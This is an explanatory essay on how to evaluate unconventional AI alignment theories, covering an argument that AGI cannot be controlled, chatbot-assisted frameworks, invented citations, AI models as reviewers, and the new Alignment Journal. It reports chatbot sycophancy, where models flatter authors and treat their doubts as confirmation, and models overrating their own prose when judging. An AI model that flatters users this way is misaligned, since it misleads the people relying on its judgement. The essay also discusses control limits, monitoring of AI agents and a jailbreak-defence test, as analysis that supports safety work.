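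Ellen's complaint about first impressions is partly fair. An odd style is weak evidence about whether an argument is sound, and experiments have found that reviewers favour famous authors. But an undefined term is more than a matter of style, because a reader who doesn't know what a premise means can't look for a counterexample to it. Ellen partly accepted this. He and Landry replaced the word "proof" with "formal reasoning", and he said he had never claimed to have a mathematical proof.

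When a reader of Petillo's post asked for a link to the proof of step 5, Ellen didn't give one. He asked whether the reader would recognise a proof written in an unfamiliar language, and wrote that there was no point moving on to the formal reasoning until people understood the argument's overall shape. In his experience, discussions usually failed if the listener spent less than a fifth of the time he spent explaining.

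### What an impossibility claim must show

An alignment proposal has to describe only one design that works, whereas someone who claims that safe AGI is impossible has to rule out every design, including those nobody has thought of. A single working design would refute the claim. A single false premise in the argument would leave the claim unsupported, though it could still be true.

Ellen's *The Control Problem* proposes the right method, which is to define "control", "AGI" and "stays safe", state the physical and logical laws that apply, and derive a contradiction. His post explains the three concepts but, as he notes, includes no formal reasoning.

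The academic paper *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) similarly argues that limits inherent to computing make it impossible in principle to contain a superintelligence. An argument of this type supposes that a checker could tell, for every program, whether it would ever harm people. If the checker were given a program that runs another program, P, and does harm only if P stops, it could tell whether P ever stops. Turing's theorem rules out a checker that can do this for every P.

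Anyone who knows the definitions can check this reasoning. It rules out only a checker that works on every program. An engineer needs to check just the program she intends to run, and some programs, such as one that prints the number 7 and stops, are plainly harmless. Landry and Ellen make a much stronger claim, which covers each self-sufficient AI individually.

A commenter on *The convergent dynamic we missed* offered several possible counterexamples and pointed out that any one of them would be enough:

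- An AI could move to biological hardware, which needs the same conditions as people.
- Many copies of an AI could keep checking one another and switch off any that had become corrupted.
- An AI could put most of its industry on planets where nobody lives.
- An AI that found the problem unsolvable could improve the world for a while and then shut itself down.

Ellen replied that an AI built like living tissue would no longer be artificial, and that the argument concerns AGI that continues to exist. Both replies fit the definitions he had already given, so he wasn't changing them to escape an objection. But the replies narrow the conclusion. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, the introduction to a series of posts on the argument, infers that the only way to be safe from AGI is not to build it. That doesn't follow if some AIs could avoid the danger by changing their hardware or shutting down.

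His reply about mutual checking is stronger. A computer can easily detect a flipped bit by comparing it with a reference copy, but a system that keeps learning is supposed to change, so it has no fixed copy of its latest code to compare against. Another reader suggested having a small, permanently fixed core supervise everything else, and Landry and Ellen would have to show that no such core could work.

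Step 7 is also open to challenge. Factories already melt silicon while people work safely nearby. Ellen grants that temperature and pressure can be controlled locally, but writes that "innumerable other conditions" can't be. His examples elsewhere include low oxygen and toxic chemicals, which people can also measure and contain.

Finally, the claim needs a timescale. Ellen distinguishes a weaker conclusion, that nobody can guarantee to keep the risk of extinction below an acceptable level, from a stronger one, that extinction becomes certain in the long run:

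$$\lim_{t\to\infty}P(\text{extinction by year }t)=1.$$

A risk that never reaches zero isn't enough to prove the stronger conclusion. At a constant 1 per cent per century, the chance of extinction is about 63 per cent after 100 centuries and keeps approaching certainty. If the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves every century, the total never reaches 2 per cent. One reader remarked that the second law of thermodynamics also makes human extinction inevitable, but that it would be remiss to leave out how long it takes. Ellen listed reasons why machines would evolve faster than living things, such as the speed of copying code, but said he couldn't calculate the actual rate. He considers the weaker conclusion sufficient reason not to build AGI. None of the counterexamples above refutes that conclusion, because showing that a safe design could exist doesn't guarantee that a particular machine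 is safe.

### Attempts at a clearer version

Landry's supporters have worked hard to restate his argument. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety* summarises one of his dialogues for general readers. Petillo's nine steps let critics say which premise they rejected. He reported becoming less sceptical as he understood the argument better. *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’*, which Ellen posted in July 2025, defines its terms more carefully. One reader called it the clearest and most persuasive version so far, but still expected a superintelligent AI to keep its errors so small that the effect might not show before the sun exploded.

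The most ambitious attempt was a project to state the claim mathematically. Ellen (2024) acknowledged in *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability* that nobody had yet proved it in mathematical notation. Landry had written his reasoning in a mix of computer programs and "precise analytical language", which Ellen said other researchers couldn't readily use. Landry and the researcher Anders Sandberg arrived at a simpler model over about eight hours of conversation.

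The model takes its name from hash functions, which scramble their input so thoroughly that changing one bit alters the output unpredictably. Suppose an AI's outputs are strings of 20 bits. If the harmful ones are those that begin with 1, a controller needs to check only the first bit, but if they are scattered as though by a hash function, a simple controller has no pattern to use. Sandberg proposed studying functions of varying complexity and "hashiness" to find out when a control system can still keep the output acceptable.

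This could give "amount of control" a unit, which step 5 lacks. If it were wrong, a critic could also demonstrate that. A theorem would still not settle how hashy a real AI is, or whether engineers could choose to build a less hashy one. The critic who had looked through Landry's book expected the result to be sound but only slightly relevant, because its premises would be too strong.

The team planned to draft a paper by April 2025. The announcement for the *Limits to Control Workshop* that June listed a paper on control limits by Sandberg, Aybars Kocoglu and Thibaud Veron as forthcoming, but it does not seem to have been published. Sandberg was to ask in his workshop talk whether any of the known theoretical limits "actually tell us anything".

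### Who should do the translating?

One answer is that Landry should make the argument easier to check, because he knows what his terms mean and every reader who has to work them out repeats the same labour. Suppose understanding the original takes 100 hours. Fifty readers would then spend 5,000 hours in total. If Landry spent 1,000 hours on a version that each reader could check in five, the total would fall to 1,250. Readers also receive many manuscripts that claim a momentous discovery in a private vocabulary, and they can't give 100 hours to each.

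Ellen answers that researchers should share the work, because an outsider may not know how to write for them and a new idea may need a new language. He argues that the stakes justify the effort, since even a critic who is 95 per cent sure that the reasoning is unsound still allows a 5 per cent chance that the whole field is attempting the impossible. He also suggested that Open Philanthropy, which had bet tens of millions of dollars on a solution existing, should spend a few million investigating whether one does.

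That is a good reason to fund some research on impossibility, but it doesn't show that this argument deserves the money, since any author who predicts extinction could make the same appeal. Ellen often compares Landry with Gödel, who also had to invent new methods. But Gödel's 1931 paper gave a detailed proof about a kind of formal system that logicians already knew, so they could check his steps whatever they thought of his conclusion.

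The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also supported QACI, gave $170,000 for Landry's formal work, and Sandberg, Petillo and Ellen all spent time on translation. Ellen asks newcomers not to look for flaws until they understand the model. But if Landry's group published one theorem about 20-bit functions, with every term defined, a mathematician could check it in an afternoon without first accepting the rest of the argument, and would then have a reason to read more.

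## Alignment frameworks written with chatbots

Paul Christiano gave up on Forrest Landry's essay partly because he couldn't find out what one of its terms meant. Today a chatbot can rewrite an author's unconventional theory as a research paper, with definitions, equations and references, within minutes. Chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), which learn to write by training on enormous amounts of text, including many research papers.

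Several alignment frameworks say openly that they were written with chatbots. *Amplified alignment* says that the ideas came from its author and that the model Opus put them into "proper terminology and academic structure". *AI alignment requires systems that distrust their own* describes how its author worked with Claude and Gemini to turn a personal method of making decisions into a formula that an AI agent could follow. Tests of the formula gave an effect of d = 4.12, which by the usual convention means that the average results with and without it were more than four standard deviations apart. That would be a very large effect, but a reader can't interpret the number without knowing exactly what the author measured.

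Formal notation used to be a weak sign that an author had studied a subject, because it took years to learn. Chatbots now let people publish equations they don't understand, so readers can no longer rely on that sign, and they have more manuscripts to read.

### Warning signs and a three-step check

In September 2025 the forum writer eggsyntax (2025) published *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, a guide for people who had mistaken a chatbot's encouragement for a scientific discovery. Chatbots tend to say what users seem to want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. They can also draw on a great deal of scientific knowledge, so their praise sounds like an expert's. As a "wild guess", eggsyntax suggested that chatbots might have multiplied by ten the number of people who wrongly believe they have made a breakthrough.

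The guide lists signs that an author may have been fooled:

- A chatbot has confirmed the breakthrough, either in a long conversation or with its memory of the user switched on.
- The author has never published peer-reviewed research in the field.
- The theory combines several fields, coins new terms, and relies on words such as "recursive", "quantum", "emergent" or "coherence".
- The chatbot praises the author's brilliance, or tells them that their doubts show the idea is valid.
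- The experts they wrote to haven't answered.

None of these signs shows that a theory is wrong, because they can also appear in serious work. MIRI published a paper called *Inductive Coherence*, and few people read Koen Holtman's proofs. The most worrying sign is a chatbot that treats doubt as confirmation, because then no objection can count against the theory.

For anyone who recognises the signs, eggsyntax recommends three steps.

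1. Ask a fresh model. The author picks a leading model that has never discussed the idea, turns off its memory, and decides beforehand how much weight to give its answer. They attach the work without saying whose it is, because models often validate work that a user presents as their own. Then they ask whether it is valid and new, whether the mathematics has errors, and whether it looks like real research or the work of someone who has been fooled.
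2. Run a test. The author states a specific, numerical hypothesis and designs an experiment that would expose it if it were false. Before running the experiment, they preregister it, which means publicly recording the prediction and the planned analysis.
3. Publish a short write-up. It should link to the fresh model's assessment, the recorded prediction and the raw data, and spend no more than a sentence on why the result matters.

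An author who gets a critical answer at step 1 will be tempted to show it to the original chatbot, which will probably explain the criticism away as it did the author's earlier doubts.

A footnote exempts pure mathematics from step 2 but gives no replacement, which leaves a gap for alignment proposals that consist of theorems. Working through an example can partly fill that gap. One commenter believed they had proved that P = NP, which would mean that every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. They had found a way to turn a hard kind of logic problem into an easy one, but later realised that turning the easy problem's solution back into a solution of the original was as hard as ever. Working through one problem from start to finish would probably have exposed the missing step.

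### Does science need an experiment?

Charlie Steiner, another commenter, thought step 2 was the weakest part of the guide. Scientists often work without a hypothesis, for example when they do surveys or build new equipment. A theorist can contribute a simpler theory that makes the same predictions as the old one, or leave the experiment to others. Steiner worried that readers would feel the guide was using unrealistic standards to win an argument with them. He preferred to ask whether the author knows the current state of the field and has done the hard work of making the idea useful to other researchers, for instance by comparing it with existing data.

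In reply, eggsyntax agreed with most of this but worried that anyone who had been fooled would seize on an exception. Many of these theories are too vague to predict anything, and some add quantities with different units, such as a level of "meaningness" and a number of seconds.

The two were writing for different purposes. A strict rule makes sense as a self-test for people whose judgement a chatbot may have distorted. Steiner's questions are better for an outsider judging the mathematics, because requiring an experiment would have excluded logical induction.

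Passing the test also doesn't make a result important. As another commenter pointed out, "There are 20 people in this classroom" may be new and is easy to test, but no scientist needs to know it.

The guide can also discourage people whose ideas have some merit. One reader recognised their own project in the list and felt crushed. They had written to experts and got no reply, so they decided to prepare the work for peer review, where someone would have to read it fairly.

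### What the forums allow

Much of the work in earlier sections appeared on LessWrong. Its 2025 policy required authors who used AI to vouch for everything in the result and to spend at least a minute on every 50 words. They also had to avoid typical chatbot style, which in practice amounted to a ban. Moderators enforced it fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on established ones.

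LessWrong adopted more explicit rules in 2026. First-time authors may not submit any AI-written text. Established users may publish it inside marked blocks that name the model. Software scores the rest of each post for signs of AI writing and automatically rejects anything above a threshold. The moderators lowered that threshold when they adopted the rules. Authors may still use AI for research, light editing and word-for-word translation.

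The moderators' main reason is that readers should be able to learn from a post what its author believes and how confidently. If a reader asks why the author is so sure of a claim, the author should be able to explain, even if they didn't write the sentence.

One established writer objected to labeling AI-written posts because several of his popular posts had relied heavily on AI, and a label would tell people to ignore them. Moderators replied that the posts looked fine and that the detector wouldn't have flagged them. Another writer dictated two-thirds of a long series, had Claude clean up the transcripts, and at first saw nothing wrong with the drafts. He later found them "basically useless" to other readers and replaced nearly every sentence. He had understood the drafts only because he already knew what he meant. His experience supports the moderators, because it shows how easily an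 author can overrate a polished draft.

At one point LessWrong received about a dozen obviously AI-written posts a day, and its moderators spent 5 to 15 minutes a day skimming and rejecting them. At roughly a minute per post, they had time to recognise the writing style but not to check the argument.

Since July 2026, the EA Forum (2026), a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, has tried labelling posts automatically according to an AI detector's score. It had previously asked authors to disclose their use of AI, but some who had barely used it wrote needless disclosures, while others claimed to have substantially edited posts that were plainly low-effort.

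Such software can reject a post even if nobody has found an error in it. *1.75% ASR HarmBench and 0% harmful responses for misalignment* reports a result that other people could check, but LessWrong automatically rejected it. The author gave a small, freely available model 400 prompts from HarmBench, a standard test that tries to provoke harmful answers. The model gave harmful answers to slightly more than half of them, but to less than 2 per cent when a short text called SEED 4.1 was loaded. Any repeat of the experiment should also include some harmless questions, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

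### One framework, step by step

*Could I have cracked the alignment code 34 years ago* gives an unusually candid account of how a chatbot-assisted framework came about. The idea came from a study project in 1992. An earlier article about it had few readers, so the author asked language models to translate it into terms that AI researchers might take seriously. The author then spent months revising the work with Claude, ChatGPT and sometimes Gemini, often asking them "Where does this break?" The resulting series of articles contains formal claims, proof sketches, simulations and open problems, and the author asks readers to find exactly where the framework fails.

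The original argument is short:

1. Every choice aims at the chooser's own well-being, even a choice that harms the chooser or others.
2. All sentient beings share this drive.
3. So they are all pursuing the same end state, an optimal state of well-being.
4. For anyone with even a trace of empathy, other people's suffering makes that state worse.
5. So the only rational goal is optimal well-being for all.

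Step 1 resembles the theory that Popper discussed with Adler. If even self-harm counts as seeking well-being, no choice could count against the claim.

Step 3 slides from everyone wanting their own well-being to everyone wanting the same thing. Two bidders at an auction both want to win the painting, but they don't want the same outcome. Step 4 is supposed to close this gap by making each person care about the others. Let $s$ be what an action does for the agent, $o$ what it does for everybody else, and $\epsilon$ how much the agent cares about them. The action's value to the agent is then

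$$V = s + \epsilon\, o.$$

Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.01, a trace of empathy. An action that benefits the agent by 5 and harms everyone else by 100 is worth 5 − 1 = 4 to the agent, so the agent takes it. Step 5 would follow if the agent could get everything it wanted without harming others, because then even a tiny $\epsilon$ would make it prefer a world where they flourish too. But alignment is difficult largely because interests can conflict. An AI might also have an $\epsilon$ of zero, and getting it to care about people is the problem the argument was meant to solve.

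The articles extend the idea to machines and argue that only a well-aligned AI can sustain itself over time. This claim is easier to test, because a misaligned AI that lasted would refute it. The author has invited critics to describe a design that stays coherent where the author predicts a breakdown. Even if the claim is true, its value for safety depends on how soon a misaligned AI would fail, since it could do enormous damage before it destroyed itself.

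The author's openness counts in the framework's favour, but it is less clear whether the chatbots improved it. The author admits that the formal articles aren't easy to read, while anyone can spot the jump from step 4 to step 5 in the plain version within minutes. A formal version would contain the same jump unless it added a premise about conflicts of interest or how much an AI cares. Repeatedly asking models for objections was sensible, but many rounds with the same few models may only produce a text in which those models can no longer find a fault.

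### Invented references

A reader who can't follow the equations can still check whether a paper's references exist. Language models sometimes invent references with plausible titles and authors. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large archives. They searched for each title in scholarly databases and then in Google Scholar. Some real references also fail this search because of formatting errors or obscure sources, so the team used the failure rate from before chatbots became common as a baseline and counted only the excess.

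By August 2025 the excess was 0.39 per cent of references on arXiv and 1.91 per cent on SSRN, an archive for the social sciences and law. The team estimated that the four archives would gain 146,932 invented references in 2025 if the trend continued.

Small teams and less experienced authors produced more invented references. On arXiv, last-named authors on affected papers had 62 per cent fewer earlier publications than those on comparable papers. However, Zhao and colleagues estimate that arXiv's moderators missed 78.8 per cent of invented references. They also traced 2,241 biology preprints with suspect references to their published versions, and found that 85.3 per cent of those references remained. The same check is therefore worth running on journal papers.

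Searching for a cited paper to see whether it exists takes about a minute. It is worth checking every reference, because most affected papers mix a few invented references with many real ones. If half of a paper's 40 references are invented, a reader who looks up five at random has a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one, but if only two are invented, looking up ten gives a 44 per cent chance. The reader should look for the paper itself, because Google Scholar now has entries for some nonexistent papers that other papers have cited.

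An invented reference is a good reason to distrust other statements that the author should have checked, but it doesn't refute a theorem whose proof is complete without it. A reference list without invented entries is weak evidence of quality, since software can remove titles that don't exist. Zhao and colleagues think authors more often cite a real paper for a claim it doesn't support, which is much harder to detect. A reader can open the two or three sources that matter most to the argument and check whether they support it.

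### AI mathematics that holds up

AI involvement alone doesn't count against a result. When people mocked the idea that language models could contribute to science, eggsyntax replied that an idea's validity depends on its content, however someone arrived at it. Two proofs from 2026 support this view, David Lorell's about natural latents and the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Both relied heavily on AI models.

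In both cases, people had settled on the statement before a model tried to prove it, and a proof checker verified whether the proof was valid. A chatbot that helps write a framework may also help choose its definitions and claims, and then evaluate the result.

Attanasio's *AI alignment impossible on current paradigms* presents a framework whose basic structure he formalised in the proof checker Lean to guard against errors in the reasoning. The framework assumes that reality has "a tilt toward relational coherence without coercion or deception", which he expects people to dispute. Lean can confirm what follows from this assumption, but readers still have to decide whether to believe it.

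### Models as reviewers

The first step of the three-step check works only if a fresh model is a fair reviewer. Readers of the guide informally tested this on 2025 models. One submitted a deliberately crank-like essay arguing that ageing extends lifespan. Gemini 2.5 Pro flattered the author, GPT-5 was more critical, and Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the author's own opinion. Gemini had also been too flattering in tests by eggsyntax, who planned to stop recommending Gemini.

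Another reader had models expand a text over many rounds, ending with GPT-5 Pro, and didn't read the result. GPT-5 Pro then ranked it above several well-known essays by human writers. A differently worded request produced the verdict that a crank had written it.

Those models are now out of date, but language models in general tend to favour their own output when used as judges. A model that reviews a chatbot-written framework may be assessing prose very like its own, so it may overrate the papers that most need criticism.

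An author shouldn't take a chatbot's approval as confirmation, because even a fairly good reviewer's approval is weak evidence when sound work is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 frameworks in 1,000 are sound, and that a model approves 90 per cent of the sound ones and 30 per cent of the rest. It will approve 9 sound frameworks and 297 unsound ones, so only about 3 per cent of those it approves are sound. Also requiring approval from a second model with the same error rates would raise this to about 8 per cent if the two models' mistakes were independent, but wouldn't raise it at all if the same prose misled both.

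Specific criticism from a model is more useful because people can check it without trusting the model, as they could with Claude Opus 5's counterexample about natural latents.

The wording of the request matters too. One commenter on the guide advised against asking a model whether an idea is new, since models readily say yes. Asking for earlier work on the same problem is better. Models tend not to report that a search found nothing, so when one does, that is somewhat better evidence than a yes that the idea is new. If the model does find earlier papers, the author can look them up and read them. For a mathematical proposal, the most useful request is probably for a small counterexample, because the author can check it by hand.

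## Peer review and the Alignment Journal

An author who can't rely on a chatbot's approval might look for human reviewers instead. In peer review, other specialists assess a work before a journal or conference accepts it. QACI and most of the early work on natural abstractions appeared without it. Readers lose more from the lack of review if reviewers do their job well, and several experiments have tested how well they do it.

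### The same paper under two names

Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and Novice*, tested whether reviewers judge a paper partly by its author's name. They used an economics paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, a former PhD student of his with 42. According to *Pandora's Box*, the team emailed 3,300 researchers and asked them to review the paper for a journal. Each invitation named only Smith, only Inoua, or neither. Of the researchers invited, 38.5 per cent agreed to review the paper when they saw Smith's name, 30.7 per cent when they saw no name, and 28.5 per cent when they saw Inoua's.

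People who agree to review a laureate's paper may be more easily impressed by fame than people who agree to review a novice's. To avoid this problem, the team took the reviewers whose invitation had named no author and randomly gave them the paper under Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name. Rejection was the recommendation of 23 per cent of those who saw Smith's name, 48 per cent of those who saw no name and 65 per cent of those who saw Inoua's.

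Everyone read the same text, so the name must have changed many of the verdicts. A reader in a hurry may have good reason to trust Smith more, but a reviewer is supposed to judge the paper by reading it. The experiment used one paper in one field, and the effect may be larger or smaller elsewhere. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* notes that controlled experiments of this kind are rare, often cover only one journal or conference, and can reach incompatible conclusions.

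An unknown alignment theorist is probably still at some disadvantage when reviewers can see who wrote the paper. If so, a rejection is weaker evidence against an unknown author's paper than against a famous author's, and an acceptance is stronger evidence in its favor.

### Two committees, one paper

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice measured how often reviewers agree. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the larger trial, from 2021. The organisers picked a tenth of the submissions at random and sent each one to two separate committees. The committees didn't know about the experiment, and the papers carried no authors' names.

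The committees disagreed about whether to accept 203 of the 882 papers they reviewed, or 23 per cent. On average they accepted 22.7 per cent. Two committees that accepted the same share by lottery would have disagreed on 35 per cent of the papers (2 × 0.227 × 0.773), so the reviewers did better than a lottery, but not by a wide margin.

A reader usually sees only one committee's decision. The trial's results give the chance that a second committee would accept the same paper:

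| What the reader knows | Chance that another committee would accept it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23% |
| One committee accepted it | 49% |
| One committee rejected it | 15% |

An acceptance roughly doubles the chance that another committee would also accept the paper, to about 50%. Committees agreed least on the papers that reviewers liked most. One set of committees chose 29 papers for special presentation and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

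Few of these disagreements seem to have been about mistakes. In four of the 203 cases, the organisers turned down a paper that one committee had accepted, because of what looked like a fatal flaw. In two more, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. The rest were presumably about matters such as how new or important the work was. But the four cases are worrying for anyone who relies on reviewers to check proofs, because a whole committee had accepted each paper despite the apparent flaw.

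Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, returned to the first trial, from 2014, in which the committees disagreed about 43 of 166 papers. They compared the scores different reviewers gave the same paper that year. After adjusting for how strict each reviewer was, they estimated that half of the remaining variation in scores came from differences between papers and half from reviewers' personal opinions.

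Cortes and Lawrence also looked up how often other researchers had cited the papers in the seven years since. Papers with higher scores had not received more citations among those accepted, but they had among 680 rejected papers that had appeared elsewhere. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. Citations measure influence, though, so this doesn't show whether reviewers could tell true claims from false ones. Agreement between committees doesn't show it either, because, as Cortes and Lawrence point out, two committees that chose papers by the number of references would be consistent without being correct.

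Alignment theory is a much smaller field with fewer settled standards, so its reviewers may disagree even more. In 2016, two of them disagreed about how hard one of MIRI's results was. Neither NeurIPS trial measured how often reviewers catch a false theorem. To measure that, somebody would have to plant errors in proofs and count how many the reviewers found.

*Is novel research worth doing* examined reviews at 49 journals and found no strong association between a paper's novelty and reviewers' recommendations. That is mildly encouraging for people with unusual theories, who sometimes suspect that reviewers punish novelty. But the papers presumably used their fields' usual terms, so we can't infer from this how reviewers would treat a theory like Forrest Landry's, which has its own vocabulary.

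### An equation that meant nothing

Another problem is that equations may impress readers without mathematical training. In *The Nonsense Math Effect*, Kimmo Eriksson (2012) asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to judge the quality of research from two abstracts, one in anthropology and one in sociology. He added to one of them a sentence from an unrelated paper, containing an equation that made no sense there. Participants tended to rate the abstract with the equation more highly, but those with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine did not show this effect.

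The participants read short abstracts and had no proofs to check, so the experiment measured first impressions. It also didn't test alignment researchers, many of whom have the kind of degree that seemed to protect people, though funders, journalists and policymakers often don't. Without peer review, a mathematician can still check a proof and mostly lacks a second opinion, but a reader who can't follow the proof has no check on it and may be more impressed than if the author had used plain words.

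### A journal for alignment theory

For years, alignment researchers mostly reviewed one another's theoretical work online. In an encyclopedia entry on the AI Alignment Forum, Pablo (2022) quotes its founders, who wrote in 2018 that they might have invested in a journal two decades earlier, but expected an online forum to provide faster and more comprehensive review.

Forum review was certainly faster. But as Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues argued in *An Alignment Journal* in April 2026, forums often give deep expert review only to the most popular work. Other researchers may have to find the flaws in their work themselves, as Max Harms did with his formula for corrigibility.

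Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay are now managing editors of the Alignment Journal, which publishes foundational research on alignment. Its eight senior editors include Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a co-author of *The Off-Switch Game*, and Paul Christiano is one of its advisers. The journal first invited selected authors to submit. On 22 October, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that the journal was open for submissions. At the time, its homepage showed four papers under review, for which the journal had found three of the nine reviewers it wanted. The homepage listed no published papers or reviews, so outsiders could judge the journal only by its rules.

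It accepts papers on three main criteria:

- Correctness: the proofs and arguments have to be right. Authors must state caveats as prominently as their seriousness deserves, in the abstract if necessary.
- Insight: the paper has to improve people's understanding of intelligent systems. A better score on a benchmark isn't enough.
- Value: for at least some alignment researchers, the paper should be the most valuable thing they could read now.

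A submission also needs a claim that would still matter if one deleted any particular model, dataset or benchmark from the paper. The claim can be a theorem, a formal framework, or even a prose argument, if it is "precise enough to be wrong".

*Delegating Authorization to Misaligned Agents*, one of the four papers under review, makes such a claim. It concerns when a panel of AI reviewers can safely approve another AI's actions, even if no reviewer shares the goals of the person in charge. Suppose this person values safety and speed equally, while one reviewer cares only about safety and the other only about speed. If both honestly report that a plan is an improvement, it must be an improvement for the person too. But if a single objection can't block a plan, the panel could approve one that gains 1 point of safety and loses 5 of speed, which leaves the person 4 points worse off. The paper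 gives an exact condition for when a panel can safely approve a plan despite a given number of objections. A critic could refute the claim by finding one panel that meets the condition and still approves a harmful plan.

By this standard, Wentworth and Lorell's conjecture about natural latents was precise enough, and so was the false lemma in their first attempt to prove it. Landry's claim about the limits of control isn't precise enough yet, though Anders Sandberg's model might make it so. QACI is harder to judge because, although the journal accepts formal frameworks, a reviewer would want to know what claim QACI's definitions support.

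None of the three criteria directly covers whether a theorem's assumptions hold for a system that somebody could build. The rule about caveats should lead authors to admit a large gap between their model and the world, but it doesn't require them to close it. The journal is especially interested in approaches that might apply to future superintelligent systems, and nobody can yet check how well a model fits those. A reader should therefore treat acceptance as good evidence that the mathematics is sound and that specialists found it useful, but still ask whether the model fits the systems it is meant to describe.

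### Negative results and quick rejections

The journal's editors say they would like more negative results, such as impossibility theorems, counterexamples to claimed guarantees, refutations of published results, and attempts at formalisation that failed for a reason the author can explain. Such work in alignment has often ended up in forum comments, where critiques like those of QACI are easy to miss. A journal that publishes refutations would more visibly reward people like Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen, who found the flaw in the proof about natural latents.

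Editors can also decline a paper without sending it to reviewers, which is called a desk rejection. According to the Alignment Journal, common reasons include:

- a report of what researchers found inside a model, with no formal claim about what such findings can establish
- a test of a model's abilities or tendencies that doesn't advance any theory
- a new dataset or benchmark
- a training technique that the author justifies mainly by its performance
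- an attack or defence that doesn't engage with theory
- a research agenda or position essay without a strong technical or conceptual contribution
- a survey without deep synthesis

This list will exclude some useful work. The experiment in which a short text made a small model give far fewer harmful answers would probably count as a defence without theory, and Leake's account of Orthogonal's approach would probably count as an agenda. The journal could desk-reject either as unsuitable without finding it wrong.

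### The preprint rule

Before submitting, authors must post their paper under their own names on one of five preprint servers: arXiv, SSRN, ECCC, PhilPapers or PsyArXiv. Preprint servers host papers that may not have been peer-reviewed. A post on LessWrong doesn't meet the requirement, which means much of the work on natural abstractions and QACI would first have to be posted on one of these servers.

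Most mathematical work on alignment would go on arXiv, where newcomers need an endorsement for the subject area they want to post in. Until January 2026 an email address from a university or research institute was often enough, but arXiv now also requires an earlier arXiv paper in the area. Everyone else has to find an established arXiv author in the field who will endorse them personally. The endorser confirms that the work belongs in the subject area but doesn't have to check that it is correct.

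An unaffiliated author with no earlier papers has to persuade a stranger to endorse them or know someone who can. This is possible, as Koen Holtman has posted self-funded work on arXiv since 2019. But the requirement brings back some of the dependence on connections that an open journal might have removed. An endorsement is also very weak evidence of quality, since the endorser need not have read the proofs.

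Since October 2025, arXiv's computer science section has accepted surveys and position papers only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them. The Alignment Journal requires a preprint before review, so the two rules together could have left an author unable to get either. The journal avoids this by making exceptions for types of paper that the appropriate server doesn't permit. The exception doesn't explicitly cover authors who can't find an endorser, but they could ask the editors for help or try another server. The other four servers don't use arXiv's endorsement system, but ECCC is for computational complexity, PhilPapers for philosophy, PsyArXiv for psychology, and SSRN mainly for the social sciences and law.

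### What the reviewers are paid to do

The journal probably helps an unaffiliated author who gets this far most by offering an expert's full attention. It pays its reviewers, which few journals do. Under a draft schedule from April, a reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 per page, or twice that for an excellent report, and another $100 for each week the report came in ahead of a four-week deadline. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, finished a week early, would earn $600. The founders thought it reasonable to spend about $3,000 on reviewers for each paper.

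Judging by Huber's invitations, experts seem slightly reluctant to read an unknown author's work, and payment might make them more willing. Researchers can also volunteer to review any paper listed on the homepage. Neither measure guarantees a suitable reviewer, and two of the four papers listed in October had no reviewer yet.

Each accepted paper will appear with a summary by one of its reviewers, which the founders originally called a reviewer abstract. They had tried this at ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference where reviewers earned $200 to $400 for a report and another $100 for an abstract. One paper there, by Abram Demski, was about when an agent that follows a particular decision theory would choose not to rewrite itself. Its reviewer, Daniel Herrmann, explained the two main theorems, then warned that they rely on strong assumptions and that readers who want new mathematics may find the proofs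 "anticlimactic". He also thought the paper would reward careful readers interested in the theory.

Herrmann's readers learn which assumptions to worry about, which is far more useful to an outsider than the word "accepted" or the unexplained praise for logical induction in 2017. The ODYSSEY instructions told reviewers to describe a weakness explicitly, not just call something weak, so that readers could decide for themselves.

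The summaries have a built-in bias because, in the plan that Riedel and colleagues described, an author who can't agree on the wording with the reviewers and editors may withdraw the paper, and then nothing appears. This gives reviewers some reason to soften their criticism, although the founders reported very little conflict at ODYSSEY. An author whose paper is rejected may choose to publish the review discussion, with the reviewers still anonymous, which would let outsiders see whether the rejection was fair. Otherwise, the public will learn only that the paper disappeared from the list.

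Reviewers at the Alignment Journal know who the author is. The founders called hiding authors' names "hopeless" now that papers appear online first and AI models can help guess who wrote them. They may be right, but in Huber's experiment, reviewers were less likely to recommend rejection when Inoua's name was hidden. An unknown author submitting to the journal doesn't have that protection and must hope that paid, careful reviewers are less influenced by names.

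The journal doesn't expect to charge fees or restrict submissions by affiliation, but it can't offer much help with an idea that isn't yet a paper. Someone with a promising intuition and no definitions will probably get a desk rejection, and would do better to look for a collaborator or discuss the idea on a forum first.

### AI tools in the review process

Authors and reviewers may use AI as they like, but remain responsible for every claim they make. Under plans published before the launch, reviewers have to disclose whether they used AI. The editors want software that finds specific mistakes in new submissions, such as a wrong calculation that an editor can confirm by reading a paragraph or two. If the software proves accurate, the journal may return flagged papers automatically and let authors resubmit once they have considered the criticism and fixed any real problems.

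The journal will use software that detects AI-written text only to pick out submissions for an editor to check more closely. It can be more lenient than LessWrong, which rejects flagged posts automatically, because it receives far fewer submissions. Reviewers may get an AI-written report on the paper, but only after they have submitted their own, so that it doesn't sway their first impressions. At a 2026 AI conference that tried AI reviews on a large scale, participants rated them above human reviews for finding technical errors, but often criticised their judgement of novelty and importance.

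### Doubts about scope and the word "alignment"

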